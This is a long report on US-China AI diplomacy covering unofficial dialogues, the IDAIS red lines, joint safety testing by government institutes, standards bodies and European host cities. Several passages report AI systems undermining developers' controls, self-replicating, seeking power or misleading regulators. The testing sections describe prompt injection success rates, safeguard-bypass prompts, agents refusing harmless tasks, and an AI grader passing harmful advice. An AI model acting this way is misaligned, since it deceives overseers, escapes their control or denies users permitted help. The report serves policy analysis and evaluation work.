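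Many organisers apply the Chatham House Rule, named after a London institute. Participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who the speaker works for. A retired general can then try out an idea without being named in the press, but outsiders cannot check later claims about who proposed what.

Participants have no fixed way of reporting to their governments. They may brief a former colleague, send a memo or publish an article. David Edelman, a long-standing member of the Brookings team, told Brookings that serving officials have little time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies and hope outsiders will do that work.

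Wording from unofficial talks can enter official texts. Two teams agree on a phrase that both can defend, a participant puts it in a briefing, and an official borrows it for a summit. Some participants later join a government and bring the wording with them. Officials seldom credit the source, so the documents may not show the talks' influence.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, in October 2023. They were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. They aimed partly to inform talks between governments, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). In a statement published just before the Bletchley summit, the participants called for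 coordinated action to prevent "uncontrolled frontier AI development from posing unacceptable risks to humanity".

At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed five red lines, which appear in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power unduly
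- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The signatories wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs, and developers to demonstrate that their systems would stay within the agreed limits. They also proposed that countries whose rules fell short in an international audit lose access to global markets, and that developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

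Some of these lines are easier to apply than others. A tester can check whether a model copies itself, but "unduly" has no agreed measure. OpenAI's agents acted on their own when they attacked Hugging Face, but whether they crossed the fourth line depends on how large a loss counts as serious.

Signing the statement did not guarantee much action. Zhang Peng, head of the Chinese developer Zhipu, endorsed the red lines, but his company then missed the deadline for the safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

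The third meeting took place in Venice in September 2024 and dealt with enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for emergency preparedness agreements between governments. National safety authorities would register models, collect incident reports, and agree on warning signs and disaster plans. An international body would bring these authorities together.

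The scientists also wanted any developer whose model exceeded certain capability thresholds to submit a "safety case" before releasing it. A safety case is a quantitative argument, open to independent audit, that would convince other scientists the design is safe. Their third request was for research on verification. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed the statement, as did an official from Singapore's media and technology regulator.

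The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 focused on deception. The 32 signatories said that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' controls, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. They repeated the call for safety evaluations, asked for red lines that outsiders could verify, and urged developers to design systems to be safe from the start.

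By the fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, misuse had become the most urgent subject. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society") reproduces the meeting's statement. The scientists predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and to write these into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Their immediate priority for biology was mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

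The London proposals are closer to current government policy than the earlier ones, because a government can protect power stations from hackers without accepting a theory about machines escaping human control. But the scientists still asked for legal limits on releases, which most governments have avoided.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings-Tsinghua series grew out of a conference in Beijing in July 2019. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua recalls in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the American side approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister at the conference about a bilateral dialogue. The first round followed three months later. The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

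Chris Meserole, who helped start the series, says the teams published nothing about it for the first few years. In the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. If American officers believe their Chinese counterparts do not understand these failures, they may expect China to deploy unsafe weapons quickly, and may cut corners themselves to keep up. Meserole thinks the memos weakened the case for cutting corners by showing that both sides understood the technology.

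The teams also used war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the scenarios, says even simple ones moved people away from their "scripts". She wrote scenarios about accidents that either country could have caused, so nobody had to begin by defending their own government. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Each side also proposed its own scenarios, and Schneider learned from the differences what each side feared most.

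The dialogue's main public product is a pair of glossaries, one from each team, though supporters sometimes describe them as a single glossary common to both sides. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains the American definitions, drawn where possible from government publications, and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) contains the Chinese ones. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk at the Munich round in February 2025, and that each team then defined nine of them.

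Parallel definitions can reveal disagreements that a compromise would hide. The American team defines an existential risk as one that would permanently harm at least a fifth of the world's population or immediately make half of the world's infrastructure or liveable environment unusable. Many AI researchers reserve the term for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Two delegations could agree to prevent "existential risks" while thinking of very different disasters.

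### The company meetings in Geneva

Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Financial Times first reported the meetings in January 2024, citing unnamed sources. According to Firstpost (2024), the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. DailyAI adds that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent, and that Google DeepMind was briefed but did not take part.

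Unlike most former ambassadors, company employees can explain how they test a model and what went wrong. In Geneva, however, few if any Chinese participants seem to have had comparable responsibility for a leading commercial model. An agreement on testing would still have needed the Chinese companies that did not attend.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reports that governments knew about the meetings. The participants published no joint text, so the meetings are at step 1 of the outcome scale. American and Chinese officials held their own talks in Geneva seven months after the second meeting, but no public evidence connects those talks to the earlier meetings.

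### The Pugwash precedent

The main historical model for such talks is the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in 1957. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first conference. The organisation and one of its founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Historians often connect Pugwash with the nuclear test ban of 1963. The United States wanted inspectors on Soviet territory to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but Moscow suspected they would spy. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes". That December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three such stations. The two governments still could not agree on the number of inspections, so they left underground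 tests, and with them the black boxes, out of the treaty.

A more ambitious claim is that unofficial talks helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that such defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Soviet leaders at first saw nothing wrong with defending their cities. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that years of conversations with American scientists helped change Soviet thinking. But Soviet leaders also had other reasons to want a limit, since their own system was expensive and worked poorly, and the United States was planning a better one.

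Even on Evangelista's account, persuasion took about eight years and depended on Soviet scientists who could reach their own leaders.

### Four premises about influence

Unofficial talks have influence only if participants learn something, they have access to officials, the officials listen, and policy changes as a result.

The glossaries give some documentary support for the first premise, since each team can compare its definitions with the other's. But much of the material came from published government documents, which a diligent reader could have found without travelling to Munich. Schneider and Meserole describe deeper lessons from the games and memos, but outsiders have no evidence of these beyond their account.

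The best-documented feature of these talks is the participants' access to government. Carnegie Endowment (2025) identifies Fu Ying, who signed three IDAIS statements, as a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, another signatory, as an important outside adviser to China's State Council. Colin Kahl, who led the American team at Brookings, had been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy. But access can disappear after an election. Kahl served under Biden, and few people in Trump's Pentagon may want his advice.

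The evidence that officials listen comes mostly from the organisers. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the red lines in Beijing. *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, a press account on Slashdot, treats the officials' presence as tacit endorsement. However, officials have good reason to be polite to famous visitors, and no published Chinese record shows what they did with the proposal. International organisations' attention to the statements is better documented. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, a UN agency, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements, and a World Economic Forum article (2025) mentions the Beijing statement in its own proposal for red lines.

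The last premise is the weakest. Kahl presents the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons as a possible success of the dialogue, and the timing is consistent with that, because Brookings recorded the same principle as common ground between the two teams seven months earlier. But the United States had already made a similar promise in 2022, while Kahl was at the Pentagon, so the American experts may have got the idea from their government. The dialogue could still have helped persuade Beijing. An internal Chinese paper citing it would be strong evidence of this, but none is public.

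The scientists in Venice called AI safety a "global public good". Ten months later, China's action plan called AI itself a "potential international public good" (in Geopolitechs's translation). The scientists were asking governments to cooperate on preventing harm, whereas the Chinese phrase better suits an argument for sharing the technology. Chinese officials did not adopt the scientists' proposal, even if they borrowed the expression.

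In the London statement of April 2026, scientists urged the United States and China to work together against AI misuse by non-state actors. A month later Bessent spoke of a protocol on this issue, but he and the scientists may simply have been responding to the same rapid improvement in AI hacking.

### Objections to unofficial talks

Critics doubt that Chinese participants can speak freely, because Chinese universities answer to the state and a careless remark could damage a career. A participant who repeats the official position can still be useful, because the other side learns how firmly Beijing holds it and which questions make people uncomfortable. But agreement from such a participant is poor evidence of independent scientific opinion. Employees of American companies cannot speak entirely freely either, since they have trade secrets to protect.

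The same people also meet repeatedly. IDAIS's published lists show that six people signed each of its first four statements, and that 21 of the 32 signatories in Shanghai had signed at least one earlier statement. Meserole says that dinners and private conversations in the early Brookings rounds built relationships that survived the move to video calls during the pandemic. Familiarity helps people speak openly, but scientists who doubt that AI could escape human control have less reason to attend, so the consensus at the talks may be much stronger than in the profession. Organisers could invite a few prominent sceptics and publish their dissent.

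Governments may also use the talks to gather information. This is partly what the talks are for, since each side wants to know what the other fears. Sharing information is riskier when a laboratory's employees discuss safety methods, because a test that shows how a model could break into a network may also help someone build a better hacking tool. Participants can reduce the risk by discussing only published research and invented scenarios, as the Brookings teams often did, but they then learn less about the newest systems, which governments most need to understand.

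Unofficial talks cannot replace official ones. According to China Daily, Kyle Chan of Brookings stresses the need for "buy-in from Beijing" because Chinese institutions need a signal from the top before they engage. Sun Chenghao, a member of the Tsinghua team, gives unofficial, or Track 2, talks a supporting role in his essay for Xiao and colleagues. He suggests that private experts begin by working out which strategic weapons, besides nuclear ones, should remain under human control. This work could help the two governments clarify their Shenzhen understanding on military decisions.

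## Joint testing, scientific reports and technical standards

Many proposals from summits and private talks depend on technical work that diplomats can't do. Setting a threshold for dangerous models, for example, requires agreement on what the evidence shows and how to test a model. Governments have sponsored joint tests, scientific reports and technical standards that could help.

| Product | Who makes it | How they settle the text | Who has to follow it |
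|---|---|---|---|
| Shared assessment of evidence | Independent scientists | The writers decide after outside review | Nobody |
| Shared test method | Government testing institutes | Trial runs and discussion | Nobody, unless an institute adopts it |
| Formal standard | Experts from national standards bodies | Drafts, comments and votes | Companies that adopt it, or that a law or contract obliges to |

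### The International AI Safety Report

The review of AI risks that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park appeared in an interim version in May 2024 and in full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, share the secretariat. A team of over 30 people wrote the second edition, and more than 100 experts contributed.

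Governments support the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by nominating reviewers, who comment on drafts but cannot veto findings. The report makes no policy recommendations and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Having a nominee on the review panel therefore does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the interim report as a joint effort by 30 countries, including the United States and China. The 2026 edition lists China but not the United States among its nominating countries, though American academics helped write it and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed drafts. Its senior advisers included Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who helped start the IDAIS meetings.

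The 2025 edition also covered bias, copyright, privacy and environmental damage. The 2026 edition omits these subjects to concentrate on risks from the most capable models, partly to complement the UN panel's work. A yearly report dates quickly between editions. According to the 2026 edition, AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

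There is little public evidence that governments have acted on the report. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the second edition. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised both thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises specific safeguards if its model reaches a given capability. Later that month his government hosted the New Delhi summit, whose declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Officials may use the report in private briefings, which would leave no public trace.

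### The network of testing institutes

Government institutes that test advanced AI models formed an international network in November 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members changed the network's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to Britain's science ministry, DSIT. Britain became the coordinator. The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their names.

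China is not a member of the network, and an invitation seems unlikely because NIST, the American agency that houses CAISI, includes countering "authoritarian influence" among its aims there. The network is at step 4 on the outcome scale because it has named members and a coordinator and meets regularly.

The network has published three joint testing exercises. The first, in November 2024, was a pilot for the two larger ones. It tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, performance in several languages, and how often the model invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. The testers used software from Britain and Singapore.

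Singapore led the second exercise, in which institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The institutes translated these into nine other languages, though for some languages they translated only part of the set. Another AI model graded the answers, then people who knew the language graded them again.

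On average, human graders found 85 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, though on privacy the English results were worse.

The testers also learned that a literal translation can change what a test measures. One prompt was meant to get the models to breach the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese answers were graded in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016, so the request was legal. In another case, the AI grader accepted a ballad in English about a gunslinger called Caleb who used illegal ammunition, but rejected the Farsi version, in which the hero had an Afghan name.

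### How one set of answers got two scores

The Japanese results show how much the grading method matters. For each model, human graders and the AI grader marked the same 400 answers to Japanese prompts.

| Model | Grader | Unacceptable answers | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | AI | 41 | 89.8% |
| Model 1 | Human | 81 | 79.8% |
| Model 2 | AI | 11 | 97.3% |
| Model 2 | Human | 30 | 92.5% |

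Suppose a government required at least 85 per cent of a model's answers to be acceptable. Model 1 would pass if an AI graded its answers and fail if people graded the same answers. Model 2 scored higher than Model 1 under both methods, so a ranking of models may be more reliable than their scores.

Humans rejected every answer that the AI grader rejected, but the grader missed about half of the answers that humans found unacceptable for Model 1. Across the exercise, it often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice. In French, for example, a model warned that removing a shop's security tag could be illegal and then suggested using a strong magnet.

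The true gap may be larger, because the human graders could see the AI's verdicts and may have followed some of them. The Japanese team recommended hiding these verdicts in future.

Changing the language can alter a score just as much. In a prompt injection, an attacker inserts text meant to make a model ignore its instructions. These attacks succeeded against Model 1 in 63.7 per cent of cases in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. In a smaller test on private and sensitive information, the same model scored slightly better in Japanese, with 91.7 per cent against 89.6 in English, but that test had about 48 questions, so the difference is a single answer.

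### Testing agents

The third exercise tested agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two sets of tests. Singapore led the set on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated, so an agent could try to send stolen money without moving real money.

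A larger closed model passed 46 per cent of these tasks on average, and a smaller open one passed 23 per cent. These scores are hard to interpret because an agent could fail by helping with fraud, by refusing a harmless task, or by being unable to carry out a harmless task.

The smaller model scored eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English on the tasks about sensitive information. The Canadian testers suspect that the model was worse at following an attacker's instructions in Farsi. If so, it could become more dangerous in Farsi as its Farsi improves.

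Translation was also harder than in the previous exercise, because the testers had to keep tasks and computer code consistent. They had to choose between identical tasks and realistic ones. For the Hindi version of some Kenyan tasks, Singapore replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service, with Airtel Money, which made the tasks more natural for an Indian user but slightly different from the originals.

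Britain led the second set of tests, on hacking. British, Australian and EU testers gave two open models 119 puzzles from two public collections, in which the model has to find hidden text. In one group of runs, the better model succeeded in 67.5 per cent of attempts on Intercode and 10.5 per cent on the harder collection, Cybench. A claim that a model "solves two-thirds of hacking tasks" therefore means little unless readers know which tasks were used.

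The testers then doubled the amount of text an agent could process before it had to stop, which made almost no difference. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's performance, although Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about which one. Repeated attempts mattered more, because on about half of the Intercode puzzles each model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. A laboratory that ran each puzzle once could therefore get a misleading result.

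Some failures were the testers' fault. One puzzle told the agent to look for a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. If two governments got different results for the same model, they would therefore have to exchange their settings, the number of attempts and the agent's logs, as well as the scores.

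The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has begun to turn such lessons into guidance. After a meeting in Seoul, it published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which institutes are not required to follow.

A country that takes part in an exercise may not be able to repeat it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya graded answers in the second exercise and wrote fraud tasks for the third, but there is no record of it running a model. If Kenya doubted a result, it might have to ask Singapore or Britain to check it. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, though the third used hacking-test software from CAISI.

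### International standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes AI standards in a joint committee with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both are based in Geneva. Each participating country has one vote, cast by its national standards body. A member proposes a subject, experts write drafts, and the national bodies comment on them. They then vote on a full draft, which passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Members may hold a final vote before publication.

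The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, for example by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and correcting problems. An auditor can certify that a company follows it, but the certificate covers the company's management and does not show that any particular model is safe. Two certified companies could test similar models and reach different decisions about releasing them.

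The third Geneva body is the ITU, the UN agency that runs AI for Good. Governments are its full members and companies can join its technical groups, whereas ISO and IEC work through national standards bodies, some of them private.

The American National Standards Institute, a private organisation, runs the secretariat of the ISO and IEC committee on AI, and American companies supply many experts. A government agency represents China in ISO and IEC, and China has more room to act as a state in the ITU. European countries vote separately in ISO and IEC, so together they have far more votes than the United States or China, although few frontier developers are European.

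A country can use standards to help its own companies. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments should base their technical regulations on international standards. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this has let Chinese actors justify requiring foreign companies in China to follow ITU standards that the Chinese actors had largely pushed through themselves. The researchers consider such misuse the exception and say that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

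### The European standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asked two bodies in Brussels, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. Their members are national standards organisations, including some from outside the EU. A joint committee drafts each standard and sends it out for public comment and a vote, a stage known as the enquiry. A second, formal vote normally follows.

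After publication, the European Commission checks whether the standard reflects the law. If it does, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow it then gain a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators presume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it has to do more to prove it. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a planned guide from the committee that contains no requirements and gives no presumption of conformity.

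The standards were not ready for August 2026, when most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI standards, blames the complexity of the work, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and legal requirements that no international standard covered. ISO/IEC 42001 could not fill the gap by itself, because it helps an organisation manage its own objectives and risks, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people.

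In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work. If a draft passes the enquiry, they can skip the formal vote and publish it, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The committee then deals with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but companies may have to apply a text with known problems. Smith reports heated disputes among the experts over working methods and participation rules.

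The first result was EN 18286, a standard on how companies manage the quality of high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it was due to gain legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU had by then postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay shows the risk of making a law depend on standards that do not yet exist.

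### What rivals can safely share

Technical cooperation is riskier for the United States and China than for the members of the testing network. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint safety research could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" compares four areas of work and argues that two are easier to share: verification and protocols. Verification means ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Protocols include safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents. Work in both areas can often rely on knowledge that both sides already have. Shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters, is riskier because people can use it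 to build models as well as to study their safety. Tests of what models can do are also riskier because they may reveal secrets or techniques for improving performance.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. According to Bucknall and colleagues, in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and an accident on either side would have threatened both.

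Verification still carries security risks. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also learn how its owner protects it, and a country that helps to build a verification tool could include a secret way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are more immediately useful to the US-China talks. The incident channel still has no agreed definition of an incident, and the two governments could write one without showing each other a model. Bessent's promise to share testing methods is harder to keep, because sharing them falls partly in one of the riskier areas.

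Some hacking tests are more sensitive than others. The network's third exercise used public puzzles, openly available models and published software, so a Chinese laboratory could repeat most of it without being invited to take part. Sharing a test that imitates the controls of a real power station would be much riskier, because it could expose the station's weaknesses.

The difficult cases lie between these two. To find out the most a model can do, testers look for the settings and tools that bring out its best performance, and attackers want the same information. The exercise's advice to try several settings on a few tasks is harmless because any competent engineer would do it anyway. Even if its inventors called it a safety test, a new technique that doubled a model's success at breaking into networks would not be harmless.

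Biological tests are harder to share than most hacking tests, and the case for keeping them secret is stronger, because the questions themselves can be dangerous. A good test covers the steps where an amateur trying to make a weapon would get stuck, so anyone who read the questions would learn some of the problems to solve, and the correct answers would be even more dangerous.

The two governments could still compare conclusions. Each could test the same openly available model with its own secret questions and tell the other whether the model had crossed an agreed threshold. If both found the model dangerous, neither would have to reveal its questions. They could also share the number of attempts, whether they used human graders and what safeguards were in place during the test.

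This arrangement would be less useful if the two sides disagreed. The Japanese results show that the grading method alone can move a score by ten points, and neither side could rule out such an error without seeing the other's answers. Bucknall and colleagues mention early work on secure systems that let outsiders run a test without seeing its data. Until such systems are reliable, the governments could first grade the same harmless answers, such as ones about ordinary laboratory work. This would show whether one side's graders were stricter before either had to rely on the other's verdict about a weapon.

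## What a European host city contributes

Governments have held many of their AI meetings in a few European places, although American and Chinese officials could discuss AI in any city with a secure room. Swiss ministers argue that the location helps. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge of the 2027 summit, calls Geneva "the natural home for this work", according to NDTV. President Guy Parmelin told the New Delhi summit that the city was "the epicentre of multilateralism", Swissinfo reports.

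A host city can offer four things. It may be politically neutral, so neither side feels it is meeting on the other's territory. It may have permanent institutions and diplomatic missions, whose staff already know the subject and each other. It may provide secrecy and security. Finally, it comes with a host government, which pays for much of the event and has its own aims.

| City | Political position | Permanent bodies | Closed talks | Host's aim in AI meetings |
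|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | Neutral, outside the EU and NATO | ITU, ISO, IEC, UN disarmament talks | Long experience | Investment and a role in AI governance |
| Vienna | Neutral, but in the EU | International Atomic Energy Agency | Long experience | A treaty on autonomous weapons |
| Paris | EU and NATO | OECD, UNESCO | Guarded sites, many journalists | Investment in French AI |
| Brussels | EU and NATO | EU institutions, NATO, CEN and CENELEC | Guarded sites, frequent leaks | Wider acceptance of EU rules |
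| The Hague | EU and NATO | International courts, chemical weapons inspectorate | Experience with courts and summits | Rules for military AI |
| Bletchley Park | NATO | None | Secluded site, easy to close | British leadership in AI safety |

Permanent institutions matter most when many governments work on a subject for years. About 180 countries have missions in Geneva, so one diplomat can follow AI standards at the ITU and autonomous weapons at the UN in the same week without travelling. Official meetings also give people a chance to hold other conversations. On the sidelines of a UN conference in Geneva on AI and security, for example, Ryan Hass and David Edelman recorded their Brookings discussion of US-China talks. Vienna has more experience of checking compliance, because the International Atomic Energy Agency sends out its inspectors from there. But two governments meeting for two days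 bring their own experts and need little from the city except rooms and interpreters.

Talks are easier to keep secret from journalists than from intelligence services. The AI companies' first meeting with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023 stayed out of the press for six months. Intelligence services, however, watch the places where diplomats gather. In 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported spyware at venues used for the nuclear talks with Iran, and Swiss and Austrian prosecutors investigated. Delegations discussing how a model's safeguards fail would interest the same services, and the host's neutrality would not protect them.

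### The case for neutral ground

The argument for a European venue usually runs like this:

1. A visit to a rival's capital costs the visitor status and invites criticism at home.
2. A meeting in a third country avoids that cost.
3. Talks are likelier to happen, or to succeed, if nobody has to pay it.
4. European cities are neutral in the AI race, so they can provide such a venue.

Research on negotiation gives some support to the idea that visitors are at a disadvantage. In the laboratory experiments in *Location in Negotiation* (Brown and Baer, 2011), people bargaining on their own ground got better terms than visitors. But the experiments did not test whether the prospect of travelling put anyone off. Diplomats also work from instructions, so nerves are less likely to affect how they negotiate. *Your Place or Mine?* (Salacuse and Rubin, 1990) points out that visitors also gain, because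 they learn about the other side and show that they are serious.

A national leader may even see a visit to the other country as a prize. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* describes how Xi broke almost five decades of precedent to welcome Trump at the airport in Shenzhen. The two then talked for an afternoon at a secluded state guesthouse and added an impromptu lunch, which kept Vladimir Putin waiting. Trump's government had tightened chip controls only days earlier. Xi could hardly have offered such treatment in a Geneva hotel, and Trump did not seem to feel diminished by it. The two presidents had also hosted each other that year, in Beijing in May and Washington in September.

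Visiting the other government's capital can be politically difficult when relations are bad. In February 2023 Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, postponed a trip to Beijing after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. That May, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Vienna, and the two governments announced the meeting only afterwards. Blinken went to Beijing in June. Sullivan and Wang met again in Malta in September, and in November Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should discuss AI.

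The two meetings between Sullivan and Wang are the best evidence that European venues have helped the AI talks, although they covered the whole US-China relationship and AI was a small part of it. Sullivan could not easily have gone to Beijing in the spring of 2023. He needed to meet Wang outside the two capitals, though he might have done so in Singapore instead of Europe.

The AI talks of May 2024 would probably have happened without Geneva. Blinken had been in Beijing on 26 April, less than three weeks before, and lower-ranking officials could have gone there with much less attention. Geneva was probably convenient, though, and its neutrality avoided an argument over who should travel.

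### What neutral ground did for arms control

Cold War arms talks provide a longer record of what host cities contribute. American and Soviet delegations began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in Helsinki in November 1969 and alternated between Helsinki and Vienna for two and a half years. Finland and Austria were both neutral, and delegates could stay for months to work through technical details. The talks produced a treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive weapons, and Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed both in Moscow in 1972.

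Neutral cities suited the delegates' long technical work. But when the delegates were stuck in 1971, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, worked out a political compromise in Washington, largely without the delegations' knowledge.

Later talks in Geneva show that a good setting can do little without support from the governments at home. In July 1982 the chief negotiators on medium-range missiles, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, agreed on a possible compromise during a walk in the mountains near the city. Both governments rejected it. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in November 1983, when new American missiles arrived in Europe. In Vienna, talks on reducing conventional forces ran from 1973 to 1989 without an agreement.

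The host city's influence is similarly limited in today's talks on autonomous weapons. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* notes that the consensus rule in the Geneva talks favours the lowest common denominator. The rule would have the same effect if the members met in Nairobi. How much blame Geneva deserves for the slow progress, or credit for keeping the talks alive, depends on how much of the result comes from the rules of procedure.

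### Whether European hosts are neutral about AI

The last step in the argument, that European cities are neutral in the AI race, is the weakest. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells AI systems in the EU, so it does not favour either American or Chinese developers. But it gives the EU a stake. An American delegation that comes to Brussels to discuss model testing is meeting in the home of a regulator that can fine American companies over it. Although Austria is militarily neutral, it is bound by the Act like every other EU member.

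The Netherlands has taken sides more clearly over chip-making machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands has never allowed it to sell these to China, and since 2023 has also required licences for some older models. It imposed these limits partly under American pressure, which continues. UA.News' *US and EU to resume talks on China* reports that a bill in the US Congress could make ASML stop supplying and servicing chip-making equipment in China altogether. Dutch officials can run a fair conference on military AI in The Hague, but they aren't outsiders in a dispute over chips.

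Four of the six places in the comparison are in NATO countries, which are not neutral about China. In 2024 NATO's leaders called China a "decisive enabler" of Russia's war against Ukraine. Brussels has the weakest claim to neutrality. According to UA.News, the United States and the EU chose it for their first official talks about China in more than two years, and France and Germany have proposed a mechanism for quickly excluding Chinese companies from the EU market. The EU also has trade disputes with Washington, but these do not make it impartial.

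Swiss neutrality dates from 1815 and mainly concerns war. It bars Switzerland from joining a conflict or helping one army against another, but does not require equal treatment in trade or technology. After Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2022, Russia stopped regarding it as neutral. That autumn, American and Russian officials planned to discuss their last remaining nuclear arms treaty in Cairo instead of Geneva, the usual place, but Russia called off the meeting. A host's neutrality therefore depends on every party accepting it, even if the host's legal status has not changed.

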